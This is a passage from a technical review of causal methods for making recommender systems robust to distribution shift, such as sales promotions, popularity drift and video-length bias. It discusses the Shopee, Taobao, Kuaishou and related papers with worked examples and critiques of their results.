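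Using the model under new conditions also requires assuming that only the mix of recorded user contexts changes and that no context is entirely new. The guarantee would not cover a shop that had recorded only summer shoppers, or one whose customers change their habits at weekends in ways the recorded information misses.

CILER also uses what varies between periods. At prediction time it draws several possible environments for the user's context and averages the resulting predictions, much as the season-aware model used the date. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove that the extra prediction error from a wrong guess about the environment is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and inferred distributions of environments. They measure error as negative log-likelihood, so the bound doesn't apply directly to rankings.

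The experiments compared CILER with thirteen other methods on simulated data, on orders from the food-delivery company Meituan split into weekdays and weekends, and on Yelp reviews split by region. Under shift, CILER was best on all twelve measures. It beat the strongest competitor by 7.6–9.6% on the simulated data, 7.6–25.6% on Meituan and 2.7–3.1% on Yelp. On unshifted data, its recall was about 6% below the best published recall on Meituan and 2% below on Yelp. Averaging over environments mattered most on Meituan, where replacing the average with a single environment reduced Recall@50 from 0.050 to 0.034.

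Only simulations can test whether CILER finds the true hidden variables, because nobody knows them for Meituan or Yelp. The recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones when the recorded information varied enough, and 0.55 when it did not. The difference supports the theorem, but 0.64 is far from full recovery, and recovery became less accurate as the number of hidden variables grew. The ranking gains on real data may therefore come from a useful summary of user context, even if the inferred environments are only roughly right.

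### Reweighting the log

Another approach, which doesn't use environments, reweights the training examples until the model's features are uncorrelated. *Deep Stable Multi-Interest Learning for Out-of-distribution Sequential Recommendation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on data from the World Cup, when interest in football and interest in basketball are correlated. The model may learn to recommend football accessories because a user is interested in basketball, which stops working after the tournament. Suppose that of 100 users, 40 follow both sports, 40 follow neither and 10 follow each sport alone. Weights of 2.5 for the single-sport fans and 0.625 for everyone else make the two interests independent and give more weight to the users who can show which sport matters. The method, DESMIL, extracts interests from each user's history and learns weights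 that minimise a measure of dependence between them, alternating this with training on the weighted examples. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 36.8% under shift and 21.7% on random splits. But reweighting can only separate interests that are represented in the model's inputs. If ice cream is the only input and summer, which isn't recorded, links it to the T-shirt, reweighting can't remove the false link because there is no second interest to separate from ice cream.

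## A sales promotion on a shopping platform: a sudden shift in production

Invariant learning compares several periods at once, so it needs old data. Large shopping platforms often train on each day's log only once, in order, and use the updated model the next day. *A Probabilistic Framework for Temporal Distribution Generalization in Industry-Scale Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this routine at Shopee, a shopping platform in Southeast Asia, and proposes a method called ELBO_TDS to make it more robust. The researchers, from Shopee and two Singapore universities, tested the method on Shopee's product search, which ranks items by each user's predicted clicks and purchases. The live test happened to include a one-day sale.

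### Yesterday's model on the day of a sale

In the paper's example, few users buy overpriced luxury goods on an ordinary day. The next day, users buy a great many of them because of heavy discounts and advertising, but the model was trained on data from earlier days and still predicts few purchases.

The error can also reverse once the sale is over. Suppose 1% of people who view a handbag buy it on an ordinary day and 5% buy it during the sale, and each nightly update moves the model's prediction halfway towards that day's rate. On the day of the sale, the model predicts 1%, a fifth of the true rate. That night the prediction rises to 3%, so the next day, when the true rate is back to 1%, it is three times too high. Two days later, it is still 1.5%. Hourly training shortens the delay, but the model then fits patterns specific to single hours.

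Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*, measured how much worse purchase predictions became during promotions at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba. Engineers there updated the prediction model daily, but during the "6.18" sale, named after 18 June, its AUC fell by as much as 10% and it predicted only a third of the purchases that took place. Promotions are common at Taobao, which held 33 in 2022, covering about half the year.

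Fresh data also has incomplete labels. A shopper may click today and buy two days later, and Alibaba waits three days before recording a click as having led to no purchase. A model trained on the sale's clicks the same night therefore treats some future buyers as non-buyers. Engineers can correct for this if the usual delay between click and purchase stays constant, but Chan and colleagues point out that it changes during a sale.

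### How far do the features drift?

Zhu and colleagues measured how much Shopee's data changes from day to day. For numerical features, such as an item's click rate averaged over three days, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Most items had a coefficient below 4, which they describe as stable. For purchase histories, they extracted sets of products that often occur together and measured how the size of the matched set varied over 30 days. Most of these coefficients were around 0.4.

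For categories, such as product types and user demographics, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

KL is the same divergence that CaseQ used as a penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. According to the main text, the divergence between the first day and the fourteenth was only marginally higher than between the first day and the second. According to an appendix, the same divergence grows over time. Both can be true if the growth is slow, but two weeks of data are not enough to tell how much the divergence would grow over a year.

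Based on these measurements, the authors hypothesize that, within a manageable period, stable factors govern what users like and how items perform, while separate factors that change over time make the observed data fluctuate around this stable pattern.

The measurements support this less than they seem to. A click rate that is zero on sixteen days and positive on the seventeenth has a coefficient of variation of 4, so a value below 4 is possible even with very large swings. The handbag's purchase rate, at 1% for thirteen days and 5% on the fourteenth, has a coefficient of only 0.8. The divergence is just as insensitive to changes in small categories, and is 0.022 if luxury goods go from 2% of product views one day to 10% the next. A sale could therefore multiply luxury purchases by five without either measure looking unusual.

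Whether a promotion breaks the hypothesis depends on how the discount affects different people and products. If it made every purchase five times as likely, a model that ignored the sale would predict too few purchases but still rank the items correctly. But a 70% discount may attract shoppers who never buy luxury goods at full price and make little difference to those who always do. The purchase then depends on both preference and discount, so the stable part alone cannot predict it. The fall in AUC at Taobao suggests that promotions there changed the correct ranking of items as well as the number of purchases.

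In the Shopee paper's causal graph, time-varying factors affect the user and item representations, and through them both the recorded features and the purchases. Filtering these factors out therefore discards information about what people will buy today, much as averaging over the seasons did in the ice-cream shop.

### Altered copies of each record

ELBO_TDS imitates fluctuations by making several altered copies of each training record, four in the reported settings. The alterations depend on the type of feature:

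- It sorts numerical features into equal-width bins and moves a value up or down by as many as two bins at random.
- It masks each item in a purchase history with a probability of 20%.
- It sets category embeddings to zero with a probability of 20%.

Only a random subset of features changes in each copy, to keep the copies realistic, but this limits the shifts they can represent. If the bins are ten sales wide, for example, an item with 45 sales can look like one with anywhere from 20 to 69. A promotion that raises the count to 500 takes it far outside that range.

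An encoder network turns each copy's features x into a representation z, and training minimises

L_pred + α (L_recon + L_prior).

L_pred is the ordinary error in predicting clicks and purchases, computed on the unaltered record. L_prior is the squared distance between each copy's representation and the average over all copies of the same record, so minimizing it makes the copies' representations more alike. L_recon is the squared error when a second network reconstructs the original features from the representation. The weight α balances the last two terms against the first.

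The objective comes from a lower bound like the one in CaseQ. With s for the stable factors, y for the user's response and q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution over representations, the bound is

log p(x, y|s) ≥ E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z|s) − log q(z|x)],

where E averages over representations drawn from q. Zhu and colleagues assume Gaussian distributions with fixed variance, for which a log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of a squared distance. The first term then becomes the reconstruction error and the third becomes the disagreement between copies, with the copies' average in place of the unknown centre. The second is the prediction term, and the last is constant.

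Without reconstruction, the network could achieve perfect agreement by giving every user the same representation. The prediction loss discourages this, but purchases are rare and may not provide enough information to preserve finer differences between users. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss often used instead of reconstruction, pulls copies of the same record together and pushes different records apart. This keeps representations distinct but doesn't require them to retain any particular detail. In the paper's example, some iPhone buyers care little about price and want the newest model. A network could place all iPhone buyers close together and lose this difference unless it had to recover their features.

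Reconstruction also undermines the claim that the method filters out time-varying factors. On the day of a sale, the handbag's original record contains its inflated sales count. The copies shift that count by a bin or two, and the network learns to recover the inflated value, which the prediction loss also uses. The method therefore teaches the network to ignore the small random changes the engineers added, but it leaves the change caused by the sale in the data.

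For the same reason, the method cannot distinguish a user's tastes from the effects of the season. Masking hides an ice-cream purchase equally often whether the user later buys a T-shirt or a cake, so the masked copies contain no evidence that the link between ice cream and T-shirts will disappear in winter while the link between ice cream and cake will remain. Comparing the same user's behaviour on different days could provide such evidence, but ELBO_TDS processes each day's data only once.

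### Invariant methods on commercial data

The researchers used three datasets. Shopee-Main has about 30 billion records from 40 days, with around 200 features. Shopee-Small covers 13 consecutive days in one smaller region. KuaiRand-1K comes from the short-video app Kuaishou and has nearly 100 features. On each dataset, the researchers trained the models on earlier data and had them predict the last period.

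The table shows AUC and GAUC, a version of AUC that measures how well a model ranks the items shown to the same user. IRM is the invariant method from the previous section, and V-REx and RVP are related methods that penalise differences in error between periods. The contrastive method, SSL4Rec*, uses InfoNCE with the same alterations as ELBO_TDS.

| | Shopee-Small clicks, AUC | Shopee-Small purchases, AUC / GAUC | KuaiRand likes, AUC / GAUC |
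|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7977 | 0.8920 / 0.8228 | 0.9053 / 0.5086 |
| Training directly on altered copies | 0.7982 | 0.8917 / 0.8249 | 0.9032 / 0.5013 |
| IRM | 0.7775 | 0.8421 / 0.7831 | 0.9043 / 0.5079 |
| V-REx | 0.7827 | 0.8446 / 0.7898 | 0.9046 / 0.5060 |
| RVP | 0.7821 | 0.8419 / 0.7838 | 0.9049 / 0.5093 |
| SSL4Rec* | 0.8012 | 0.8894 / 0.8228 | 0.9072 / 0.5020 |
| ELBO_TDS | 0.8042 | 0.8934 / 0.8297 | 0.9112 / 0.5191 |

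All three invariant methods did clearly worse than ordinary training on Shopee-Small, where their AUC for purchases was about 0.05 lower. On KuaiRand they performed about the same as ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the methods failed to find the true invariant factors, and that they overfitted because they were trained on data from earlier periods several times. Ordinary training and ELBO_TDS used each day's data only once.

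That difference in procedure makes it hard to say how much the invariance penalty contributed to the loss. Models like these can overfit badly on a second pass through the same data, a problem Chan and colleagues also had to work around. A fairer comparison would have repeated the data in ordinary training too. Neighbouring days in one region may also differ too little to reveal which associations are unstable. The result is a good reason not to add IRM in this form to a daily training routine, but it is weaker evidence about whether invariance is a useful goal.

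On Shopee-Small, ELBO_TDS improved the AUC for purchases by only 0.0014, but it improved GAUC by 0.0069 and the AUC for clicks by 0.0065. The contrastive method did better than ordinary training on clicks and worse on purchases, as expected from the argument for reconstruction. The Shopee-Small figures have no error ranges. On Shopee-Main, ELBO_TDS improved AUC over ordinary training by a daily average of 0.93% for clicks and 0.69% for purchases.

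An ablation casts some doubt on the role of realistic drift. Zeroing category embeddings, without the other two alterations, matched the full method on purchases (AUC 0.8935) and gave about two thirds of its improvement on clicks. Randomly hiding inputs is a standard way to prevent overfitting even when nothing changes over time, so part of the benefit probably comes from reduced overfitting.

The best GAUC on KuaiRand is 0.519, barely above guessing, despite a high AUC of 0.91. The models can separate users who often press "like" from users who rarely do, but they can hardly predict which videos a given user will like. The pooled ice-cream model had a similar weakness, since it could only separate summer shoppers from winter ones. A recommender ranks videos for one user at a time, so the improvement in AUC on KuaiRand would be of little use to it.

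### Two weeks of live traffic

In the A/B test, Shopee assigned 10% of its traffic to the old system and 10% to a system with ELBO_TDS. Over two weeks, the value of sales per user was 2.33% higher with ELBO_TDS, and human evaluators' ratings of relevance and user experience rose by 0.2%. Shopee's search narrows the candidates in stages. In a later test, using ELBO_TDS only in the coarse stage, which cuts millions of items to thousands, raised sales value per user by 0.6%. Using it only in the next stage, which cuts thousands to hundreds, raised sales value per user by 2%.

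A gain of 2.33% is large for a single change to a mature system, and random assignment makes this much better evidence than the offline scores. But the paper gives no error range, and a few expensive orders can have a large effect on sales per user. The ranking formula also combines the model's predictions with price:

score = click^γ₁ × purchase^γ₂ × (1 + λ × price).

Engineers tuned γ₁, γ₂ and λ for business results. If they retuned them only for the new model, part of the gain may have come from the formula. The company also tested its own product. Others can use the published code to check the method offline, but they cannot repeat the live test.

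The sale took place during those two weeks. Beforehand, users clicked and filled their carts but put off buying. On the day, they bought what they had planned to, and afterwards all activity dropped. Shopee usually switches from daily to hourly training at such times, so the researchers tested each model on the hour after its latest update. With ordinary training, AUC and GAUC dropped sharply and recovered only later in the day, while with ELBO_TDS they dipped slightly at midnight. The paper shows the hourly results only as curves.

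Shoppers' behaviour before the sale suggests how hourly training could go wrong. The coming discount is a common cause of two behaviours, adding a coat to the cart and waiting to buy it. In the log, a full cart therefore predicts that the shopper will not buy in the next hour. A model that updates every hour can learn this link all evening, just before it reverses at midnight.

ELBO_TDS may have done better because its additional loss terms made it follow the evening's data less closely, which left less to undo. The researchers could test this by running ordinary training with smaller updates, or by keeping last week's model in place until the sale had started. Without such a comparison, the hourly curves show that the system handled one sale better, but not that it removed a spurious correlation. The overall gain doesn't show this either, because it covers two weeks and the sale lasted only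 one day.

### Learning from the previous sale

Sales recur, so a platform can also learn from past ones. The Taobao method, Historical Data Reuse (HDR), describes each day by its recent purchase rates and by the share of product views going to categories that surge during promotions, such as cosmetics. It finds the two most similar days from past promotions and fine-tunes the current model on them, with weights to correct for differences between the old sale and the new one. The old records have complete labels, because everyone who was going to buy has done so. Waiting for the first ten hours of data from the new sale improved the match enough to raise online performance, even though it delayed the fine-tuned model by ten hours.

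Chan and colleagues report that HDR raised the purchase rate by 16% and revenue per thousand impressions by 9% on Alibaba's display advertising during the November 2022 sale. These gains come from a promotion, so they aren't comparable with Shopee's two-week average. They suggest that much of the behaviour during a sale is worth learning from, and that a model shouldn't treat it all as noise.

More recently, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *COTTI*, tested models on over 100 million records from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site. The records are from 11 November 2025, the day of China's largest online sale. TemporalExpertNet is another recent method for promotions. The last column divides predicted purchases by actual ones, so 1 is ideal.

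| Model | AUC | Predicted / actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Daily updates only | 0.7902 | 0.929 |
| Daily updates, with promotion features | 0.7981 | 1.051 |
| HDR | 0.8001 | 0.931 |
| TemporalExpertNet | 0.8101 | 0.930 |
| COTTI | 0.8127 | 0.943 |

Adding features that describe the promotion is the season-aware approach from the ice-cream shop example. It produced about a third of COTTI's improvement in AUC over daily updates, but it predicted the number of purchases more accurately than COTTI did.

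COTTI uses the calendar too. It raises predicted purchase probabilities near the peak of a sale, and raises them more when the model's predictions are less certain. It also encourages similar representations of a user's ordinary and promotional behaviour, which is closer to a real comparison across conditions than Shopee's artificial copies. In an A/B test against HDR from 1 to 10 December 2025, COTTI raised the purchase rate by 3.14% and revenue per thousand impressions by 2.68%, again without error ranges. The test ended two days before the 12 December sale, and by then Fliggy had moved all its traffic to COTTI, so there was no control group that day.

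During training, COTTI also gives less weight to promotional records that differ from a user's earlier interests. A record two standard deviations farther from those interests than another counts about one-twentieth as much. Huang and colleagues found that with this weighting, the share of purchases that the model ranked near the top rose by 0.34 percentage points in categories the user already knew and fell by 0.08 points in new ones. The loss is small and could be noise, but the weighting can discount real purchases. If a traveller who always books economy flights buys a luxury hotel package in a sale, the weighting treats that purchase much like idle browsing.

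## Popular items and short videos: item properties mistaken for preference

A sale raises purchases for a day or two, but some item properties raise the recorded response whenever the item appears, whether or not the user likes it. People click on a video partly because many others are watching it, and they finish a 10-second video more often than a 5-minute one because it takes less time. A recommender that treats clicks and finished views as signs of taste will overrate popular items and short videos.

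### Popularity affects what users see and what they click

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, treat popularity as a confounder:

```
              Popularity (Z)
               /          \
              v            v
     Item shown (I) ---> Click (C) <--- User (U)
```

The arrow from popularity to the click represents conformity, since many people choose what others choose. The arrow from popularity to the item shown represents the recommender, which shows popular items more often because the log it learned from is full of them. The two arrows form a backdoor path between showing an item and getting a click. Popular items collect clicks from people who might have preferred something they never saw, and a model trained on those clicks favours popular items even more.

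Popularity also drifts over time. The researchers split each of their three datasets into ten periods of equal length and defined an item's popularity as its share of all interactions in a period. They compared the periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhu and colleagues also applied to Shopee's data. In all three datasets, popularity changed between neighbouring periods, and the difference from the first period grew with time.

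### Training with popularity as a separate factor

Their model scores a user u and an item i with a product:

score = match(u, i) × popularity^γ

The match is a positive number computed from the user's and the item's embeddings. The exponent γ controls how much popularity affects the score. The researchers tried values from about 0.02 to 0.25. At γ = 0.1, an item ten times as popular as another gets a score 26% higher for the same match. Training fits the embeddings with the popularity factor in place, so the embeddings don't have to account for all the extra clicks on popular items.

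Backdoor adjustment averages this score over all levels of popularity. The match doesn't depend on popularity, so it factors out of the average. The remaining factor, the average of popularity^γ, is the same for every item and doesn't affect the ranking. In practice, adjusting means dropping the popularity factor after training and ranking items by the match alone. The researchers call this version PD, for popularity-bias deconfounding.

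A second version, PDA, puts popularity back, using a forecast for the period in which the recommender will run:

forecast = latest popularity + α × (latest popularity − previous popularity)

Suppose a football video rose from 0.1% of all clicks to 0.3%, while a chess video fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. With α = 0.5, the forecasts are 0.4% for football and 0.1% for chess. If a user's match is 1.1 for football and 1.2 for chess, PD recommends chess. PDA recommends football, because football's forecast is four times as high and this multiplies its relative score by 4^0.1, or 1.15. If PDA used the latest popularity instead of the forecast, it would recommend chess, because the multiplier would be only 1.5^0.1, or 1.04.

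PDA as a whole doesn't need the adjustment formula. Its final score is the trained model's ordinary prediction at the forecast level of popularity, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues point out that this equals the prediction under intervention on their graph. PDA is therefore close to the season-aware model in the ice-cream shop, with popularity in place of the season, except that a video platform has to forecast popularity, while the shop can look up the date.

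PD is needed because item popularity drifts, but it also depends on that drift. It became far less accurate when the researchers gave each item a single popularity value for the whole log. To tell whether people click on an item because it is popular or because it is good, the model has to compare the same item at different levels of popularity, which it can't do if the item's popularity never changes.

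The method's measure of popularity has two problems. First, the logs record only positive responses, not the items that users saw and ignored. The popularity factor therefore mixes the recommender's tendency to show popular items with users' tendency to click on them, although the causal argument depends on separating these effects. Second, an item's popularity in a period includes the clicks that the model is learning to predict, as well as later ones. Popularity is then partly a result of showing the item, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's rule forbids adjusting for such a variable. Using the previous period's popularity in training would avoid the second problem.

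### How much comes from recent popularity

The three datasets were about two weeks of clicks on short videos from Kwai, years of film ratings from the Chinese review site Douban, and eleven days of likes on Tencent's short-video platform. The models trained on the first nine periods. For the tenth, they ranked every item a user had not yet interacted with. The table gives Recall@20, the percentage of wanted items that appear in the top twenty.

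| | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items in the whole log, same for everyone | 0.14 | 2.18 | 1.45 |
| Most popular items in the latest period, same for everyone | 0.74 | 3.98 | 3.60 |
| Ordinary training | 0.54 | 2.74 | 5.53 |
| PD (popularity removed) | 1.43 | 4.53 | 7.15 |
| Ordinary training × popularity forecast | 2.01 | 4.86 | 10.72 |
| PDA (popularity removed, then forecast) | 2.88 | 5.65 | 13.98 |

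On Kwai and Douban, recommending recently popular items to everyone worked better than a personalised model trained in the ordinary way. This is strong evidence of drift, because recommending the most popular items from the whole log worked worse than the personalised model on all three datasets.

The fifth row matters most for judging the causal argument. Multiplying an ordinary model's scores by the forecast, without changing its training, beat PD on every dataset and provided 61–73% of PDA's total improvement over ordinary training. Training with popularity as a separate factor then raises recall by a further 16% on Douban, 30% on Tencent and 43% on Kwai, but a developer who could make only one of the two changes would gain more from adding recent popularity. Using the latest period's popularity unchanged gave almost the same recall as PDA's forecast on Douban and about 3% less on the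 other two datasets, so the forecast can be simple.

These gains may be smaller in live use. The test counts responses to items the platforms displayed in the last period, and their existing recommenders probably displayed many popular items. A popularity forecast can therefore score well by predicting what the old recommender would show. The paper doesn't include an A/B test, which would measure how users respond when the new method chooses the items.

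### When popularity signals quality or demand

Some items are popular because they are good, such as a well-made film, and others because of current events, such as football videos during a tournament. In both cases, popularity helps predict what a new viewer will enjoy, even one who doesn't follow crowds. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give these reasons for keeping part of the popularity effect, though their graph has no variable for quality. If quality raises both popularity and clicks, it is another confounder, and the popularity factor measures quality together with conformity.

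Tests that remove popularity from the test data can hide how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring these signals. In *Robust Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) used several kinds of test. On Yelp, one test set had the same mix of popular and obscure businesses as the training data, and another gave every business roughly equal weight. On Douban, they trained on the earliest 70% of ratings and tested on the latest 20%. The table shows Recall@20 in per cent for an ordinary matrix-factorisation model, which scores each user–item pair by the dot product of its embeddings, and for five ways of correcting it.

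| | Yelp, usual mix | Yelp, balanced | Douban, later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8.01 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| IPS-CN | 7.35 | 0.91 | 1.74 |
| CausE | 5.58 | 0.73 | 2.03 |
| SAM-REG | 4.58 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| MACR | 4.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| PopGo | 10.75 | 0.95 | 3.33 |

IPS-CN gives less weight to interactions with popular items, CausE uses a small balanced sample to guide training, SAM-REG penalises correlation between scores and popularity, and MACR subtracts an estimate of the item's direct effect. All four did better than the ordinary model on the balanced test but worse on the other two tests.

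The Douban result is the most useful for a working recommender because the shift between training and test data comes from the passage of time. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each set of ratings was from an even spread over all films. It was 1.47 for the training data and 1.43 for the later test data, so ratings remained about as concentrated as before, although popularity may have moved to different films. Films did not become equally popular, which is the change some methods are designed to handle.

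Choosing MACR's correction strength by accuracy on ordinary validation data would have switched the correction almost off, which means that the correction reduced accuracy on such data. The researchers therefore set the strength by hand, which partly explains MACR's very low score on Douban.

PopGo first trains a "shortcut" model that uses only the number of interactions each user and item has had. While the main model trains, PopGo multiplies its score by the shortcut model's score to reduce how much the main model learns about popularity. It then recommends with the main model alone. Its 34% gain on the usual Yelp mix is hard to attribute to removing a popularity shortcut, since the shortcut still works there. The ordinary model was also trained with a different loss, which compared each chosen item with one other item, while the loss for PopGo's matrix-factorisation version compared it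 with 64. Part of PopGo's gains, including the 13% on Douban, could come from that difference.

*Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends PDA with a method called CausalEPP, which learns a separate quality value for each item. It also measures how much each user likes popular items by the share of their recent interactions that went to the most popular fifth of items. CausalEPP forecasts both this share and each item's popularity from moving averages.

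CausalEPP was trained on the first nine tenths of three logs and tested on part of the final tenth. With LightGCN, a model that passes embeddings along the links between users and items, it raised Recall@20 over the best competitor by 6% on Douban and 5% on Amazon music ratings. Replacing every item's popularity with the average at prediction time reduced performance by 41%. Leaving out quality reduced it by 9%, and replacing the forecast with values found by direct search reduced it by 4%. The 41% drop measures how much a model trained to use popularity depends on it, so it doesn't show how well a model trained without popularity would perform.

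Tan and colleagues also retested the 2021 methods. On Douban, PD and PDA again raised Recall@20, from the base model's 2.27% to 3.32% and 4.09% respectively. On Amazon music, PD fell slightly below the base model, but PDA raised recall from 5.28% to 6.98%. On Ciao, another ratings dataset, both methods raised recall but lowered NDCG. Ciao has about 13 ratings per item over eleven years, too few to measure an item's popularity reliably in any one period.

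CausalEPP personalizes an item's popularity effect by multiplying it by e^(−α|s − p|), where s is the share of the user's interactions that went to popular items and p is the item's share of all interactions. This is meant to strengthen the effect when the user's taste and the item's popularity agree. But s ranges from 0 to 1, while p is tiny in a catalogue of thousands of items. With α = 0.5, as in the experiments, a user with s = 0.9 gets a multiplier of about 0.64 for every item, and a user with s = 0.1 gets about 0.95. As written, the formula gives popularity *less* weight for users who like popular items. Unless the code rescales p, this may be one reason removing the multiplier from training reduced performance by only 3%.

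*Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how strongly LightGCN mixes information from different items. Recall rose by 1.5–3.1% overall and by about 20% for items outside the most popular fifth, though on Pinterest it fell by 2% for popular items. These results are evidence that the method finds less popular items better. They don't show how it would perform when popularity changes, because the paper describes its training, validation and test split without mentioning time order.

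### Why viewers finish short videos

Video length produces a false sign of preference even if nobody is influenced by what others watch. Suppose a bored viewer has a 1% chance of leaving in each second and a keen viewer has a 0.5% chance. These invented rates are the same for videos of every length, so any difference between the rows comes from length alone.

| Video and viewer | Chance of finishing | Average time watched |
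|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, bored | 90% | 9.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds, keen | 95% | 9.8 seconds |
| 5 minutes, bored | 5% | 95 seconds |
| 5 minutes, keen | 22% | 155 seconds |

The direction of the bias depends on which response the platform records. If the recommender counts finished views, a 10-second video that bores the viewer scores higher than a 5-minute video that the viewer likes, with a completion rate of 90% against 22%. If it counts seconds watched, a boring 5-minute video scores higher than a 10-second one that the viewer likes, with 95 seconds against 9.8.

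*Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (2022), published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, calls a property of this kind a confounding feature. Leaving it out of the model's inputs is unlikely to work, because training on the log can still encode it in the item embeddings. For example, a comedy channel that makes only short clips will have many finished views, and the model can encode this in the embeddings of the channel's videos without receiving their length.

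The Deconfounding Causal Recommendation (DCR) framework uses backdoor adjustment over the values of the confounding feature to estimate P(Y|U, do(X)), where U is the user, X is the item's other features and Y is the response.

Suppose the viewer in the table finds comedy boring and is keen on cooking. Among comedy videos, 90% last 10 seconds and the rest last 5 minutes. The shares are reversed for cooking. The viewer finishes 82% of comedy videos and just under 30% of cooking videos, so an ordinary model recommends comedy. If the two topics are equally common, half of all videos are short. Weighting the two lengths equally changes the completion rates to 48% for comedy and 59% for cooking, which puts cooking ahead.

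The ice-cream shop lost sales by ignoring a known season. Ignoring a video's known length can still be sensible, because a finished view is useful mainly as a sign that the viewer liked the video, whereas a T-shirt sold in summer is a real sale. But if length is part of the viewer's taste, averaging over lengths discards that preference. Someone waiting for a bus, for example, may want a 10-second video *because* it is short.

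### Comparing videos of similar length at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, wanted to predict how many seconds people would watch. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) report that longer videos had longer watch times on the app and that views shifted towards them over eleven months. They attribute this shift to the platform's goal of increasing watch time. People may also have uploaded more long videos, but the chart doesn't separate the two explanations.

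In their causal graph, length affects watch time both directly and through the videos that the recommender shows. They want to remove the second effect but keep the first, since people naturally spend longer on longer videos. Their method is called D2Q, for duration-deconfounded quantile, and has four steps:

- It divides the training records into groups of equal size by video length.
- Within each group, it replaces every watch time with its percentile, the share of views in the group that were no longer.
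- It trains one model to predict these percentiles for all groups.
- For a new video, it predicts a percentile and converts it back into seconds using the group's own records.

Percentiles stop long videos from dominating the training error. With squared error, a mistake of 60 seconds on a long video counts 144 times as much as a mistake of 5 seconds on a short one. After the conversion to percentiles, an error of ten percentage points counts the same for a video of any length.

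To apply this to the invented videos, suppose half the views at each length come from keen viewers and the model predicts the average percentile for each kind of viewer.

| Video and viewer | Average percentile for that length | Converted back to time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, bored | 91% | 10 seconds |
| 10 seconds, keen | 95% | 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes, bored | 42% | 75 seconds |
| 5 minutes, keen | 60% | 128 seconds |

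Comparing views within the 5-minute group clearly separates keen viewers from bored ones, but it hardly does so within the 10-second group, because about 93% of those views run to the end and tie for the highest percentile. For very short videos, a platform would need another signal, such as replays or likes.

The last column also shows that D2Q doesn't stop a recommender from favouring long videos. A ranking by predicted seconds still puts the 5-minute video that bores the viewer well ahead of the 10-second one that the viewer likes. This happens because D2Q deliberately keeps the direct effect of length, which suits a platform that wants more watch time. A platform that wanted to rank by liking couldn't use the percentiles directly either, because ties give even bored viewers of 10-second videos a very high percentile.

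Zhan and colleagues derive D2Q from backdoor adjustment, which would average the predictions for all video lengths. In the next step of the derivation, however, they replace that average with the prediction for the video's own length group, so D2Q conditions on length. That is probably the better choice, because the adjustment formula would require predicting how long people would watch a nonexistent five-minute version of a 10-second video.

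### Offline and live results

The offline test used 1.35 billion views by 47 million users. XAUC is the share of random pairs of views for which the model correctly predicts which view was longer, and XGAUC measures the same thing within each user's views. All the models had the same input features.

| Prediction target | XAUC | XGAUC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time itself | 0.684 | 0.638 | 28.2 |
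| Percentile, all lengths together | 0.708 | 0.656 | 36.5 |
| Percentile, 30 length groups | 0.715 | 0.666 | 26.5 |

Predicting percentiles of watch time, without grouping videos by length, gave almost four fifths of D2Q's total gain in XAUC and about two thirds of its gain in XGAUC. Much of the ranking benefit therefore comes from a target less sensitive to very long views, a statistical improvement that needs no causal graph. Grouping videos by length contributed the rest and was essential for predicting watch time itself, since the mean error rose to 36.5 without it. With 50 or 100 groups, results were slightly worse because each group had fewer records for calculating percentiles.

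In the live test, Kuaishou gave 5% of its users a version of D2Q with an extra network component for video length, and another 5% a model that predicted watch time directly. Each group contained more than 15 million people. Over 24 hours, total watch time was 0.746% higher with D2Q, compared with a typical improvement of about 0.1% at the company. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no statistically significant change.

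The increase in watch time is much larger than chance would explain in groups this large. It is weaker evidence that D2Q reduced the bias towards long videos, because showing more long videos would also raise watch time. Comparing the average length of the videos shown in each group would have checked this directly, but the paper doesn't report those averages. The test also lasted only one day, so it couldn't show whether the new system slows the shift towards longer videos over several months.

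### A fixed property and a drifting one

Length is easier to correct for than popularity because it is known and fixed at upload. A video that nobody has seen can be placed in the right length group immediately, but it has no popularity history to forecast from. Popularity also depends on the recommender, since showing an item produces clicks that make it more popular.

A video's length never changes, so a log can't show how the same viewers would respond to a longer version. The video can only be compared with others, which may differ in topic and quality. An item's popularity does change, so the log contains the more direct comparison that PD needs, between the same item at different levels of popularity.

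Because of these differences, a table of watch times by length suits the video-length problem, while the popularity problem needs frequent measurement. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured popularity over shorter and shorter parts of the last training period, PDA's performance improved on both Kwai and Douban, then declined slightly on Kwai because the shortest periods had too few clicks per video. A length table can use far more data, but it still needs updating. Viewers may have less patience for a 5-minute video on a weekday morning than on a Sunday evening, and a table built from one day's records would apply that day's habits to the next.

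## An advertising system's earlier choices: confounding made by the recommender

Popularity confounds a log partly because earlier recommenders showed popular items more often. Any other information that guided a recommender's past choices can have the same effect, even if the company recorded all of it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* how this can happen in systems like those of their employer, the online advertising company Criteo.

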